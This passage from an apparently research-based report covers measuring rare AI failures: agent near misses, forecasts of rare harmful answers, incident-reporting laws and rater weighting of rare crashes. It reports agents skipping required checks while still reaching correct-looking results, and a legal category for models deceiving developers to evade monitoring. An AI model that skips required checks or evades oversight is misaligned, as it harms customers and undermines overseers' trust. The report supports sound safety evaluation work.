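The curve from the first experiment underestimated crashes in a second simulator experiment, where another 100 people drove on similar roads but the speeds of the other cars varied more. The curve implied about three crashes among the close calls, but there were nine. This suggests that an AI developer's forecast from test conditions may not hold in real use, and that a forecast for one version of a policy may not hold for the next.

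### Agents that skip a check

Software agents have near misses too, but they are harder to recognise. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) defines one as a run in which an agent reaches the right result without making a check that the rules require. In one example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking and says they made it that morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours, so the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the final record is correct, and a test that compares only final records will count the run as a success.

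The team finds these cases in four steps:

1. A language model turns the company's written rules into small programs, one for each action that changes data, such as cancelling a booking.
2. When an agent has taken such an action, software runs the matching program and notes what information it looks up.
3. The software searches the earlier part of the run for the same lookup, or for another that would have given the agent the same information.
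4. If it finds none, it marks the action as a near miss.

The search in the third step is easy to get wrong. One of the researchers tested it by labelling about 400 runs by hand. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 found every near miss with no false alarms, but most of the cases that GPT-5.1-Codex's code flagged were false alarms.

Six models, all of which now have successors, each made 200 runs on a set of simulated airline tasks. Near misses made up 4% to 8.5% of all runs, and 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed data. The check agents skipped most often was whether a flight was still available before they moved a customer onto it.

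Rabinovich and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's rate of near misses and its rate of open rule violations, so near misses can't yet be used to forecast violations. GPT-5-chat had the highest rate of near misses but broke rules in only 12% of runs, the lowest rate of the six models. Six models are too few to rule out a connection. An agent can also break a rule after making every check, if it misunderstands what it finds.

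A more basic difficulty with using skipped checks as a forecast is that how often they lead to failures depends on the customers as well as the agent. Suppose an agent cancels without checking in 10% of requests, and 1 customer in 200 gives a false booking date. If the two are unrelated, the agent wrongly cancels in 1 request in 2,000. But if customers discover after release that the agent takes their word for it, many more may lie, and the share of skipped checks that end in failure can rise quickly. There is also no distance to measure, as there is in a near miss on the road, because the agent either made the check or didn't.

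A developer can still use near misses to fix the agent without forecasting anything. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) treats a skipped step as a failure even if the final action was allowed. Its system follows each conversation, compares it with a map of the required steps, and tells the agent which steps remain. On average across three kinds of customer service, a GPT-5.4 agent completed 62% of tasks correctly in all four attempts with the system, up from 42% without it.

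### Questions that a model almost always refuses

The probability that a language model will answer a dangerous question works somewhat like a distance from failure. A single refusal doesn't show how small that probability is. If the model answers twice when asked the same question 10,000 times, the question has an *elicitation probability* of about 1 in 5,000. Another question might have a probability of 1 in a billion, even though both look equally safe in an ordinary test.

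Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast the riskiest question that a model will meet after release. They measure the probability p for each of several hundred test questions, convert it to a score of −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. They then fit a straight line:

ln(share of questions that score at least this high) = a × score + b

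Extending the line from a test of 1,000 questions gives the score that only 1 question in 100,000 should reach. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^−4. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, and on a straight line it falls to two thirds of its previous value with each tenfold increase in the number of questions. The riskiest of 10,000 should therefore have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

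The team, mostly from Anthropic, tested this with 100,000 machine-written questions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any answers. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth.

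Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of thousands on average. Many of these errors probably concerned tiny probabilities, since the average difference between forecast and truth was less than 0.02. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous mistake because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time.

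Jones and colleagues also calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer in a whole release, which can be high even when no single question is very risky. If 10,000 questions each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

All their tests drew the later questions from the same source as the earlier ones. But real users change what they ask, and people who want harmful answers learn from failed attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even harmless-looking rewordings of a question can change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. Low probabilities for one set of wordings are therefore weak evidence that the probabilities will be low for another.

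### Making failures common on purpose

Angell and colleagues estimate very small probabilities with fewer samples by altering the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one, so an answer that is 100 times as likely from the altered model counts as a hundredth of an answer. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

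*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies failures that extra safety training has made rare. Its method reverses the effect of that training, and goes further in the same direction, until the failure is common enough to measure. It then works back to the rate in the safety-trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 labelled samples and a scan that needs no labels, the method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

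In both methods, the failures of the altered model have to resemble those of the original. *PosteriorBench*, a test that Xun, Johnson and colleagues published in November 2026, examines whether they do. The researchers collected a billion answers from a small language model and picked out rare behaviours, such as swearing, to learn what the model's genuine failures looked like. They then tried various ways of producing the same behaviours more often. None was both efficient and faithful to the genuine failures. For example, altering the model's internal activity produced swear words in the middle of gibberish, while the original model swore in ordinary sentences. Methods that imitated the genuine failures more closely also gave more accurate estimates of how common they were.

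The study raises a problem for any search for near misses in language models, though it didn't test the forecasts of Jones and colleagues and its model is tiny by current standards. Xun and colleagues point out that most behaviours either happen or don't, with no visible halfway stage. An agent that has never tried to break into a website may leave no sign of how close it came to trying.

### What AI developers have to report

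Laws on AI incidents mostly cover harm that has already happened. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from January 1, 2027.

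California's definition covers four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth can apply when nobody has been hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is effectively a narrow category of near miss, and it would not include an agent that skips a required check without causing harm.

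In the European Union, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, which the law defines by their consequences, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks companies that report a serious incident to include any related patterns they have found, such as data on near misses. The regulator therefore receives these data only after a serious incident that they might have helped to prevent.

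None of these rules requires developers to report near misses in general, or the number of runs in which they occurred, so regulators couldn't calculate a rate from the reports. Regulators also lack the steady supply of minor warnings that aviation gets from its voluntary reporting system.

### The same cause

Every method in this section assumes that the warning event and the catastrophe have the same cause. That was true of the United crew's escape in 1974, but not of the injuries in BP's figures.

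Near misses in a traffic simulation can fail to predict real crashes if they arise in unrealistic ways. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, simulated five junctions in Leeds and used near misses between the simulated cars to forecast real crashes. With a model trained on recordings of human drivers, all five forecasts fell within the 95% intervals around the recorded crash rates. Those intervals were wide because each junction had fewer than three crashes a year. When the team pooled the data from repeated simulations, only three of the five forecasts fell within the intervals. With a standard model that drives by fixed rules, every forecast was zero or invalid. Its traffic volumes were realistic, but its near misses didn't come about as they do between human drivers.

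Counting simulated crashes directly gave even worse estimates. At one junction, the crashes simulated by the model trained on human driving worked out to 47,304 a year, while the real junction had between two and three. The training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes, so the model had learned how people get into dangerous situations and recover, but not how they fail to recover.

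A developer can make the same mistake with the delivery robot. Suppose that in 1 delivery in 2,000, the robot also hits a glass door that its camera failed to detect. These crashes come without warning, so they don't appear in the log of close passes. The developer trains the robot to keep its distance, and close passes fall from 20 per 1,000 deliveries to 2. At one crash for every 20 close passes, the forecast is 1 crash in 10,000 deliveries, which would make the smooth robot better than the cautious one. Including the glass-door crashes raises the true rate to 6 in 10,000, so the smooth robot is still the worse choice.

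## Do raters judge better when told the failure rate?

A developer who has a log of crashes can show it to the raters. Text next to the clips could state that the cautious delivery robot made 1,000 deliveries without a crash and that the smooth one made 1,000 deliveries and crashed once. A rater who knows that a crash loses 10,000 points can then calculate that the smooth robot earned 999 × 12 − 10,000 = 1,988 points and the cautious one 10,000. Few raters will do this calculation, so the benefit depends on how seriously they take a crash rate of 1 in 1,000 without it.

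A policy's failure record is most useful when raters choose between two finished policies. In the 2017 procedure, both clips come from the same policy, so they would carry the same record and it couldn't help raters choose between them. Raters would need a figure for the behaviour on screen, such as "robots that take this corner at this speed crash once in 1,000 times". Someone who takes that figure seriously will vote against the fast corner in every clip, just like a rater who judges by regret.

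### How much does a stated 1 in 1,000 count?

According to prospect theory, people who choose from stated odds don't multiply each outcome by its probability. They multiply it by a *decision weight*, which is too large for small probabilities and too small for moderate and large ones. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed this formula for the weight of a loss with probability p:

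w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

If δ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The further δ falls below 1, the more people exaggerate small chances. The median δ for losses in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment was 0.69. For a crash rate of 1 in 1,000, the top of the fraction is then 0.0085 and the bottom is 1.011. The weight is therefore about 0.0084, roughly eight times the true probability.

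A rater who gave crashes this weight would treat the smooth robot's crashes as a loss of 84 points per delivery instead of 10, and would easily choose the cautious robot. In prospect theory, losses also count 2.25 times as much as equal gains, and large amounts count less than in proportion to their size because the theory raises them to the power 0.88. Together, these two adjustments turn the crash's loss of 10,000 into one of about 7,450, so the rater still rejects the smooth robot.

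The same rater would also reject some good robots. A robot that earns 12 points per safe delivery and crashes once in 10,000 deliveries is better than the cautious robot. But the formula gives its crashes 17 times their proper weight, so it would seem to the rater to lose about 5 points per delivery. On this curve, raters would prefer a robot that earns 12 points only if it crashed less than about once in 230,000 deliveries, even though once in 5,000 is good enough.

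These figures extend the formula well beyond its evidence. Tversky and Kahneman fitted it to the choices of 25 graduate students, described the fit as reasonably good for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and tested nothing below 1%. Even at 1%, the amount of exaggeration varied with the stake. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to a sure loss of $3, or 1.5 times the average loss of $2, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to a sure loss of $14, or 3.5 times the average loss of $4. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether.

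The choice of formula also matters. The economist Drazen Prelec proposed another popular curve, w(p) = exp[−(−ln p)^δ]. With δ at 0.69 in both, the two curves are nearly identical at 10% but diverge at lower probabilities.

| Stated chance of a crash | Weight, Tversky and Kahneman's formula | Weight, Prelec's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 17% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 2.3% |
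| 0.01% | 0.17% | 0.98% |

These curves would be hard to distinguish in an experiment with common probabilities, but they differ almost threefold for the smooth robot and nearly sixfold for the better one.

There is good evidence for the general pattern. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found an average sensitivity to probability of 0.68, where 1 means no distortion. But the estimates varied widely, and study features explained only about a fifth of the variation. How the experimenters asked the question was one of the better predictors.

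Few studies test probabilities as low as 1 in 1,000. Hajimoladarvish (2017), in *Very Low Probabilities in the Loss Domain*, asked people to choose between imaginary losses, some with chances as small as 1 in 100,000, and measured how much weight they gave each probability without assuming a formula. People gave most of the small probabilities too much weight, but in some conditions more than half of the participants gave too little weight to a chance of 10% or 1%. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes laboratory experiments on insurance and warranties in which many people offered nothing for cover against a rare loss, apparently because they thought it wasn't worth worrying about.

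An average curve is misleading if some raters ignore the stated failure rate and others exaggerate it. Suppose the first group votes like the raters who missed the danger in a close pass, and the second like those who recognised it. The smooth robot then loses only if more than 40% of raters are in the second group. The developer therefore needs to know how many raters ignore a crash rate of 1 in 1,000, which an average weight of 0.0084 doesn't show.

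### Dread and the wording of the number

People's fear of a hazard depends on much more than how often it does harm. From the 1970s onwards, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power. Two clusters of qualities, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the differences. Dreaded hazards seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, while unfamiliar ones are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Ordinary people's ratings of risk followed dread most closely, whereas experts' ratings mostly followed the expected number of deaths.

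Raters may find one crash in 1,000 more alarming from a delivery robot than from a human courier, because the robot is new and a pedestrian has no control over it. Their general attitude to robots probably matters too. Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, had people watch short videos of robots near humans, including one in which a four-legged robot walks towards somebody and the clip ends before any collision. People who disliked robots more rated the ones in the videos as more dangerous, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.55 in two experiments. Two raters given the same clip and the same crash rate could therefore vote differently because their attitudes to robots differ.

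People may nearly ignore an outcome's probability when the outcome is vivid enough. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) describes an experiment on avoiding a painful electric shock. The median person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a $20 penalty instead, raising the chance from 1% to 99% increased the payment 18-fold.

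Sunstein and Zeckhauser ran their own test, asking Harvard law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. With a plain description, the average was $59 for a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and $241 for a risk of 1 in 100,000. When the description emphasised how gruesome and painful the cancer was, the averages were $211 and $250. Some groups had as few as 13 people and the payments were hypothetical, but the result fits the shock experiment.

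A developer could make raters reject the smooth robot by describing its crash in graphic detail. This would work if the alternative were the cautious robot, which never crashes. It would work badly if the alternative were a slightly slower robot that crashed once in 10,000 deliveries, because raters who respond only to the horror of a crash would see little difference between the two records. They might then choose the smooth robot for its speed, even though it is more dangerous.

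The form of the number can change decisions even when the risk stays the same. In 2000, Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused, compared with 21% of those told that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. A count may bring actual violent people to mind more readily than an abstract percentage does.

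Counts can mislead too, because people attend to the number of victims and neglect the total. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high. *Comparison of the Distortion of Probability Information in Decision Under Risk* mentions reports that relative frequencies can reverse the usual pattern, leading people to underweight small probabilities and overweight large ones.

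The safest way to show raters each policy's failure rate is probably as a count out of the same total. "10 crashes in 10,000 deliveries" and "1 crash in 10,000 deliveries" are easier to compare than "1 in 1,000" and "1 in 10,000", where the more dangerous policy has the smaller denominator.

A common total may not be enough, because most people have no sense of whether 10 in 10,000 is a lot. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant and gave them comparisons, such as the risk of dying in a car crash. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to tell low probabilities apart. For the delivery robot, that context might be the crash rate of human couriers on the same streets, or the number of crashes a whole fleet would have in a week.

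Some of the distortion may come from the difficulty of the calculation. *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention* (Pachur and colleagues, 2018) tracked which information people looked at before choosing, and found that those who paid less attention to the probabilities had more strongly distorted weights. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) asked people to value fixed payments, which carried no risk but were split into parts to resemble a lottery. People made much the same errors as with real lotteries. If Oprea is right, raters would do better with an average value per delivery that the developer had already calculated. But a developer who can calculate that average already knows how bad a crash is, and has little need for raters to compare 2 points with 10.

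### Showing the record and the clips together

Because of the description-experience gap, raters may give rare failures too much weight when told the failure rate and too little when they watch clips. A rater given both might weight rare failures about right or might use only one source.

A written record of past deliveries falls between a stated probability and personal experience. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, studied this middle case in two experiments with 513 people, who chose between a sure amount and a gamble. One group drew their own samples from the gamble while the screen kept a record. A second group saw the finished record of draws by a partner in the first group, and a third read the same proportions as exact probabilities. If someone in the first group drew seven gains and one loss, their partner in the second group saw that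 list, and their partner in the third read that the chance of a loss was 12.5%.

Klingebiel and Zhu then fitted Tversky and Kahneman's formula to the choices. The exponent was 0.78 for people who read probabilities, 0.94 for those who read a sample and 1.22 for those who drew one themselves. On these estimates, the three groups would treat a 10% chance as about 15%, 11% and 6% respectively. People who read somebody else's record therefore came closest to the correct weight, which gives some support to showing raters a log. But the uncertainty ranges overlap a good deal, and the main analysis left out samples in which the rare outcome never appeared.

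That omission matters because the smooth robot has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 deliveries without a crash. Raters would then see a record with no crashes, and those who trusted it would choose the smooth robot with more confidence than if they had seen only clips.

Klingebiel and Zhu use a measure they call statistical confidence to show how little such a record proves. It treats every possible failure rate as equally likely at first, then updates on the record. After one crash in 1,000 deliveries, there is a 98% chance that the robot crashes more often than once in 5,000 deliveries, which would make it the worse choice. After no crashes in 1,000, the chance is still 82%. The starting assumption is pessimistic, since few developers think a robot is as likely to crash on half its deliveries as on hardly any. Still, a report of no crashes in 1,000 deliveries should mention that the rate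 could be as high as 3 in 1,000. People in the experiments responded to the strength of the evidence, and those who saw samples responded more than those who read exact probabilities.

Raters may think a record conflicts with what they have seen even when it doesn't. A robot that crashes once in 1,000 deliveries has a 67% chance of completing 400 without a crash. If the record shows one crash in 1,000 deliveries, another 20 safe ones should change the estimate only to 1 in 1,020. A rater who has just watched those 20 may find them much more convincing than the written record.

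Experience seems to weaken the effect of stated odds. In a 2008 experiment, Ryan Jessup and colleagues gave everyone the full odds of a series of gambles and told half of them the result after each choice. Those who saw results gave small probabilities less weight than those who didn't, even though the odds remained available. This fits the experiment that Erev describes, in which people drifted towards the gamble. People in both experiments saw the results of their own choices, which raters don't. But a developer who shows raters the crash rate only once, during training, probably shouldn't expect it to influence their four-hundredth comparison.

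Another approach is to explain the number with simulated experience. People read the odds and also watch a computer draw outcomes from them. Imai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Oprea and Ferdinand Vieider in which adding such samples to fully described gambles eliminated the usual distortion. The samples contained no new information, so they must have helped people understand what they had read. Klingebiel and Zhu cite a 2007 experiment in which people also decided better with sample outcomes beside the stated odds than with the odds alone.

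Simulation can also reassure people. In a 2013 study of investment decisions, Christine Kaufmann, Martin Weber and Emily Haisley found that people who sampled simulated returns took more risk and thought a loss less likely than people who only read about the fund. That can help investors who are too afraid of shares, but the same reassurance would be dangerous with the smooth robot, because a short simulation would rarely include a crash.

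A picture of the whole distribution avoids this problem. The screen could show 10,000 dots for each robot, one per delivery, with crashes in red. The smooth robot would have about ten red dots and the better robot about one. Every rater would see the crashes, out of the same total for both robots.

### Correcting for raters who exaggerate

If raters distort stated risks in a predictable way, a developer could leave the display unchanged and correct for the distortion when fitting the reward. Tung, Wu and colleagues tried this in July 2026, in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, with a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. The robot could take one of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each action in each scene, the team ran 50 simulations and recorded five features of every outcome, including progress towards the goal, distance from pedestrians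 and collisions. Each comparison was then a choice between two sets of 50 possible outcomes instead of two clips.

The raters were simulated. Some valued an action by its true average, while others followed prospect theory, with loss aversion and extra weight on rare outcomes. Tung and colleagues fitted two kinds of reward model to the raters' choices. The standard kind assumed that raters use true averages, while the other estimated the reward and the raters' distortions together.

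The correction is necessary in principle because exaggerated weights and exaggerated harms produce similar votes. Suppose that raters see the smooth robot's full range of outcomes and weight its crashes at 0.0084. They then vote as if crashes reduced its average score by 84 points per delivery. A standard model given the true rate of 1 in 1,000 will estimate the harm of each crash at about 84,000 points. A model that allows for the exaggeration can recover the actual figure of 10,000.

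In the tests, the model that allowed for distortion chose clearly better actions in new scenes when raters followed prospect theory, and its advantage grew with more comparisons. The standard model did better when raters used true averages, because the distortion model's extra parameters only made learning harder.

This shows that the method can work if raters behave as it assumes, but not that real raters do. Tung and colleagues say that tests with people are still to come. Fifty outcomes are also too few for a failure as rare as the smooth robot's. There is a 95% chance that none of the 50 includes a crash, and if one does, the model uses a crash rate of 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 1,000, even before any weighting.

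A bigger worry is that the correction may go in the wrong direction. It assumes that raters give rare harms too much weight, which is plausible if they see the whole range of outcomes, as they would with the field of dots. But suppose that raters watch a single uneventful clip of each robot, while the reward model receives the full range, and they choose the smooth robot 80% of the time. The corrected model would treat them as having known about the crashes, exaggerated them and still chosen that robot, which would imply that they hardly mind crashes. Its estimate of the harm would be about an eighth of the standard model's, which was already far too small.

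Even raters who watch many deliveries may need the opposite correction. Klingebiel and Zhu estimated an exponent of 1.22 for people who drew their own samples, which means those people gave rare events too little weight. If that curve held at 1 in 1,000, a rate far below any they tested, raters would treat a crash as if it happened about once in 4,600 deliveries, and the two robots would look almost equally good to them. A developer would therefore have to measure the distortion separately for each way of showing the evidence, using real raters and failures about as rare as those that matter.

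## Which changes to sampling, labels and training restore the weight of rare failures?

A reward learned from human comparisons can give too little weight to a rare crash by an otherwise smooth delivery robot. Raters may never see the crash, their votes don't record how bad it was, and training may cap the penalty or average it away. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others.

### Searching for failures

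If raters never see failures, a developer can search for them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions would make an AI system fail. The DeepMind team tested this on a simulated car that had to avoid walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay on its feet.

The predictor had to learn from examples of failure, but the humanoid typically fell only once in 110,000 episodes under its finished policy. The researchers therefore trained the predictor on earlier versions of the policy, under which the humanoid fell far more often. To find a failure in the finished policy, software drew many random starting conditions, picked the one with the highest predicted danger, and ran the policy from there.

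In the median case, this search found a car crash after 5 episodes instead of about 1,000, and a humanoid fall after 33 episodes instead of 110,000. Finding a fall took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the conditions that had caused failures during training. This often beat random testing on the humanoid, but in one case it found no failures because the policy had learned to handle those conditions, though it still failed in others.

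The search can also help a developer choose between policies. The team compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in its training. Random testing couldn't rank 36 of them, because none of those 36 fell. Testing guided by the predictor soon identified the weak ones and led to a choice more than three times as reliable.

The method works only if the finished policy fails in much the same way as earlier versions did. A fault that appeared only late in training would be missing from the predictor's data. The tester must also be able to set the starting conditions, which is easy in a simulator but hard on a real street. Developers of language models more often ask people to search for failures by hand, or they alter the model to make its failures more common.

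### Weighting failures back to their true frequency

Suppose a search for the smooth robot's failures produces 100 deliveries, half of which end in a crash. Their unweighted average is −4,994 points. A robot that earned 12 points per safe delivery and crashed only once in 10,000 deliveries would be better than the cautious robot, but it would get the same average if half the deliveries found by its search ended in a crash.

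The remedy is to count each delivery by how common it is in normal use compared with how common it was in the search. Crashes make up 0.1% of normal deliveries and 50% of the search, so each one counts as 0.002 of a delivery. Each safe delivery counts as 1.998. The weighted average is

[50 × 1.998 × 12 + 50 × 0.002 × (−10,000)] / 100 = 1.99

which is the smooth robot's true average. This example uses the crash rate to find the weights, but a real tester doesn't know it. The weights come instead from how much more often the search software picked each starting condition than normal use would.

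With such weights, Uesato and colleagues could estimate the car's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, from 750 episodes instead of 11,000. For the humanoid, the same estimate took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. The estimate can still be too low if the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous condition as safe, because the search will then seldom test it. When people hunt for failures by hand, nobody knows how likely they were to try each situation, so the weights can't be calculated.

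Reweighting doesn't help much if the labels are only votes. If half of the smooth robot's deliveries in the comparisons end in a crash, it wins 42.5% of the votes and loses to the cautious robot. The better robot would lose by the same margin. Reweighting returns the smooth robot's share to 79.9%. Oversampling crashes therefore changes a ranking based on votes only by exaggerating how often crashes happen. Searching for crashes is much more useful when the label also records how bad each one was.

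### Expert ratings of rare driving scenes

Waymo has used a related approach to build a public test for self-driving software. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collects 4,021 recordings of unusual scenes, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. In one sample of about 6.4 million miles of driving, automatic rules and an AI model marked 0.1% of the miles as unusual. People then discarded about 70% of those, leaving 0.03% of the original miles.

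Trained experts marked the moment when the critical event first became visible. Software then proposed possible paths for the next five seconds, and the rater chose three to score, including at least one good one. Because raters scored these paths instead of what the car had actually done, they could judge dangerous driving without anyone having to drive dangerously. They could see what the other road users did next, though, so outcome bias may still have affected their scores.

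Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Collisions and near misses both count as safety faults. Under these basic deductions, a path whose only fault was a collision would score 8, which is above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. A real collision would usually involve several faults, though, and raters may deduct more when faults occur together.

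The scoring of driving software further shrinks the difference between bad and catastrophic failures. A system's score falls as its planned path departs from highly rated ones, but never below 4. A system that drove perfectly in 999 scenes and into a crowd in the thousandth would average 9.994 out of 10. At least one team has used this score as a training reward. Its system, Poutine, reached 7.99, the highest of the six methods that the researchers describe in detail, but its reward was the same for a bad path and a catastrophic one once both had reached the floor.

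Waymo's approach therefore makes raters much more likely to see rare situations, but does little to record how bad the worst mistakes are. It also might not catch the smooth robot, whose crashes happen at an ordinary corner.

### Comparing sets of episodes

Raters could also compare sets of episodes instead of single ones. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a simulated household robot that searched for objects. The robot's policy could put more or less weight on five goals, including speed and safety. Each set contained episodes produced with similar weights, and the researchers used people's comparisons to infer which weights those people wanted.

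| What people compared | Labels | Episodes shown | Match with experts' weights (1 is perfect) | How often people preferred the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single episodes | 50 | 100 | 0.36 | 55% |
| Sets of two | 25 | 100 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Sets of five | 10 | 100 | 0.86 | 59% |

The last column gives results from a test in which people saw two episodes and chose the one that better suited a described situation, so guessing would give 50%. The system learned more from the same amount of footage when people judged it in sets, probably because differences in style are easier to see across several episodes.

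Showing raters sets of deliveries instead of single ones lowers the crash rate at which the smooth delivery robot starts to lose. Suppose raters reject the smooth robot 95% of the time when its set contains a crash, and choose it 80% of the time otherwise. It then loses most comparisons when more than 40% of its sets contain a crash. That threshold is a crash rate of 40% with single deliveries and about 10% with sets of five. At the robot's actual rate of 1 in 1,000, each set would need 511 deliveries, or 85 hours of footage, to pass the threshold.

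This calculation assumes that one crash can outweigh any number of smooth deliveries. In the theory that Hwang and colleagues give for their method, however, a person prefers a set if they would prefer more than a certain share, such as two thirds, of its episodes taken one by one. Four smooth deliveries would then outweigh one crash. A developer who uses sets should tell raters to consider the total harm in each set, and check that they do.

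### Asking how bad a crash is

A direct question can recover the severity that votes leave out. Tell the rater that the smooth robot is 2 points better on every safe delivery, and ask how often it would have to crash before the cautious robot became equally good. If p is the rater's answer and C is the number of points a crash loses, the two robots are equal when

12 × (1 − p) − p × C = 10, so C = 2/p − 12

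A rater who answers 1 in 5,000 has revealed a crash cost of 9,988 points, which is close to the true 10,000.

The question also works without a points scale. An answer of 1 in 5,000 means a crash is about 5,000 times as bad as the smooth robot's ordinary advantage is good. In the reward fitted earlier, that advantage was 1.386, so the crash should score about −6,930 rather than the −2.94 it got from votes alone.

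People may find it hard to name a rate, but the developer can work it out from a series of choices. The developer asks which robot the rater would choose if the smooth one crashed once in 1,000 deliveries, then raises or lowers the rate depending on the answer. If the rate at which the rater switches robots lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in a million, about four choices narrow it down to a factor of two. The developer needs to do this only once for each kind of harm, such as a broken parcel or an injured pedestrian, and can use the result for every clip in which that harm appears.

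This method is weak because people distort small probabilities. A rater who thinks a crash is equivalent to losing 10,000 points but follows Tversky and Kahneman's curve will answer about 1 in 230,000, and the developer will conclude that a crash is equivalent to losing 460,000 points. A rater who underweights rare events as much as Klingebiel and Zhu's samplers did will answer about 1 in 1,080, which implies a loss of about 2,100 points.

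Both estimates are badly wrong, but both correctly rank the smooth robot below the cautious one. At 2,100 points per crash, the smooth robot appears to average 9.9 points per delivery, just under the cautious robot's 10. The high estimate distorts the scores of good robots more. At 460,000 points per crash, a robot that crashed once in 100,000 deliveries would appear to average 7.4 points instead of its true 11.9.

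A developer can detect the distortion by asking raters a second question in which the smooth robot's advantage doubles from 2 points to 4. Without distortion, the acceptable crash rate would roughly double too. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, it rises 2.7-fold, from 1 in 230,000 to about 1 in 84,000. If raters answer consistently enough, a developer who sees this pattern can estimate the curve and correct for it.

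The developer could also remove chance from the question by asking raters whether it would be worth making 5,000 deliveries slower to prevent one crash. The trade-off is the same, but the crash is now certain, so there is no small probability for raters to distort. They might still have little feeling for the difference between 5,000 deliveries and 50,000.

Whitfill and Slocum's willingness-to-pay data suggest that people can usefully report how strongly they prefer one option to another, but nobody appears to have tested whether such questions can be used to set the penalty for a rare catastrophe.

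### Separate judgements of harm

A rater who casts a single vote must weigh speed against danger. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is a method for language models that separates the comparable judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowd workers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using a list of 14 kinds of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings and safety marks. The cost model scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero.

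Training raises the average reward while trying to keep the average cost under a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the quantity to be raised as

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

The number λ sets how strongly harm counts. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once the model meets the limit. Dai and colleagues compared this adjustable λ with seven fixed values between 0.01 and 100. High fixed values made the model safer but less helpful, low values did the reverse, and even moderate values balanced safety and helpfulness less well than the adjustable λ.

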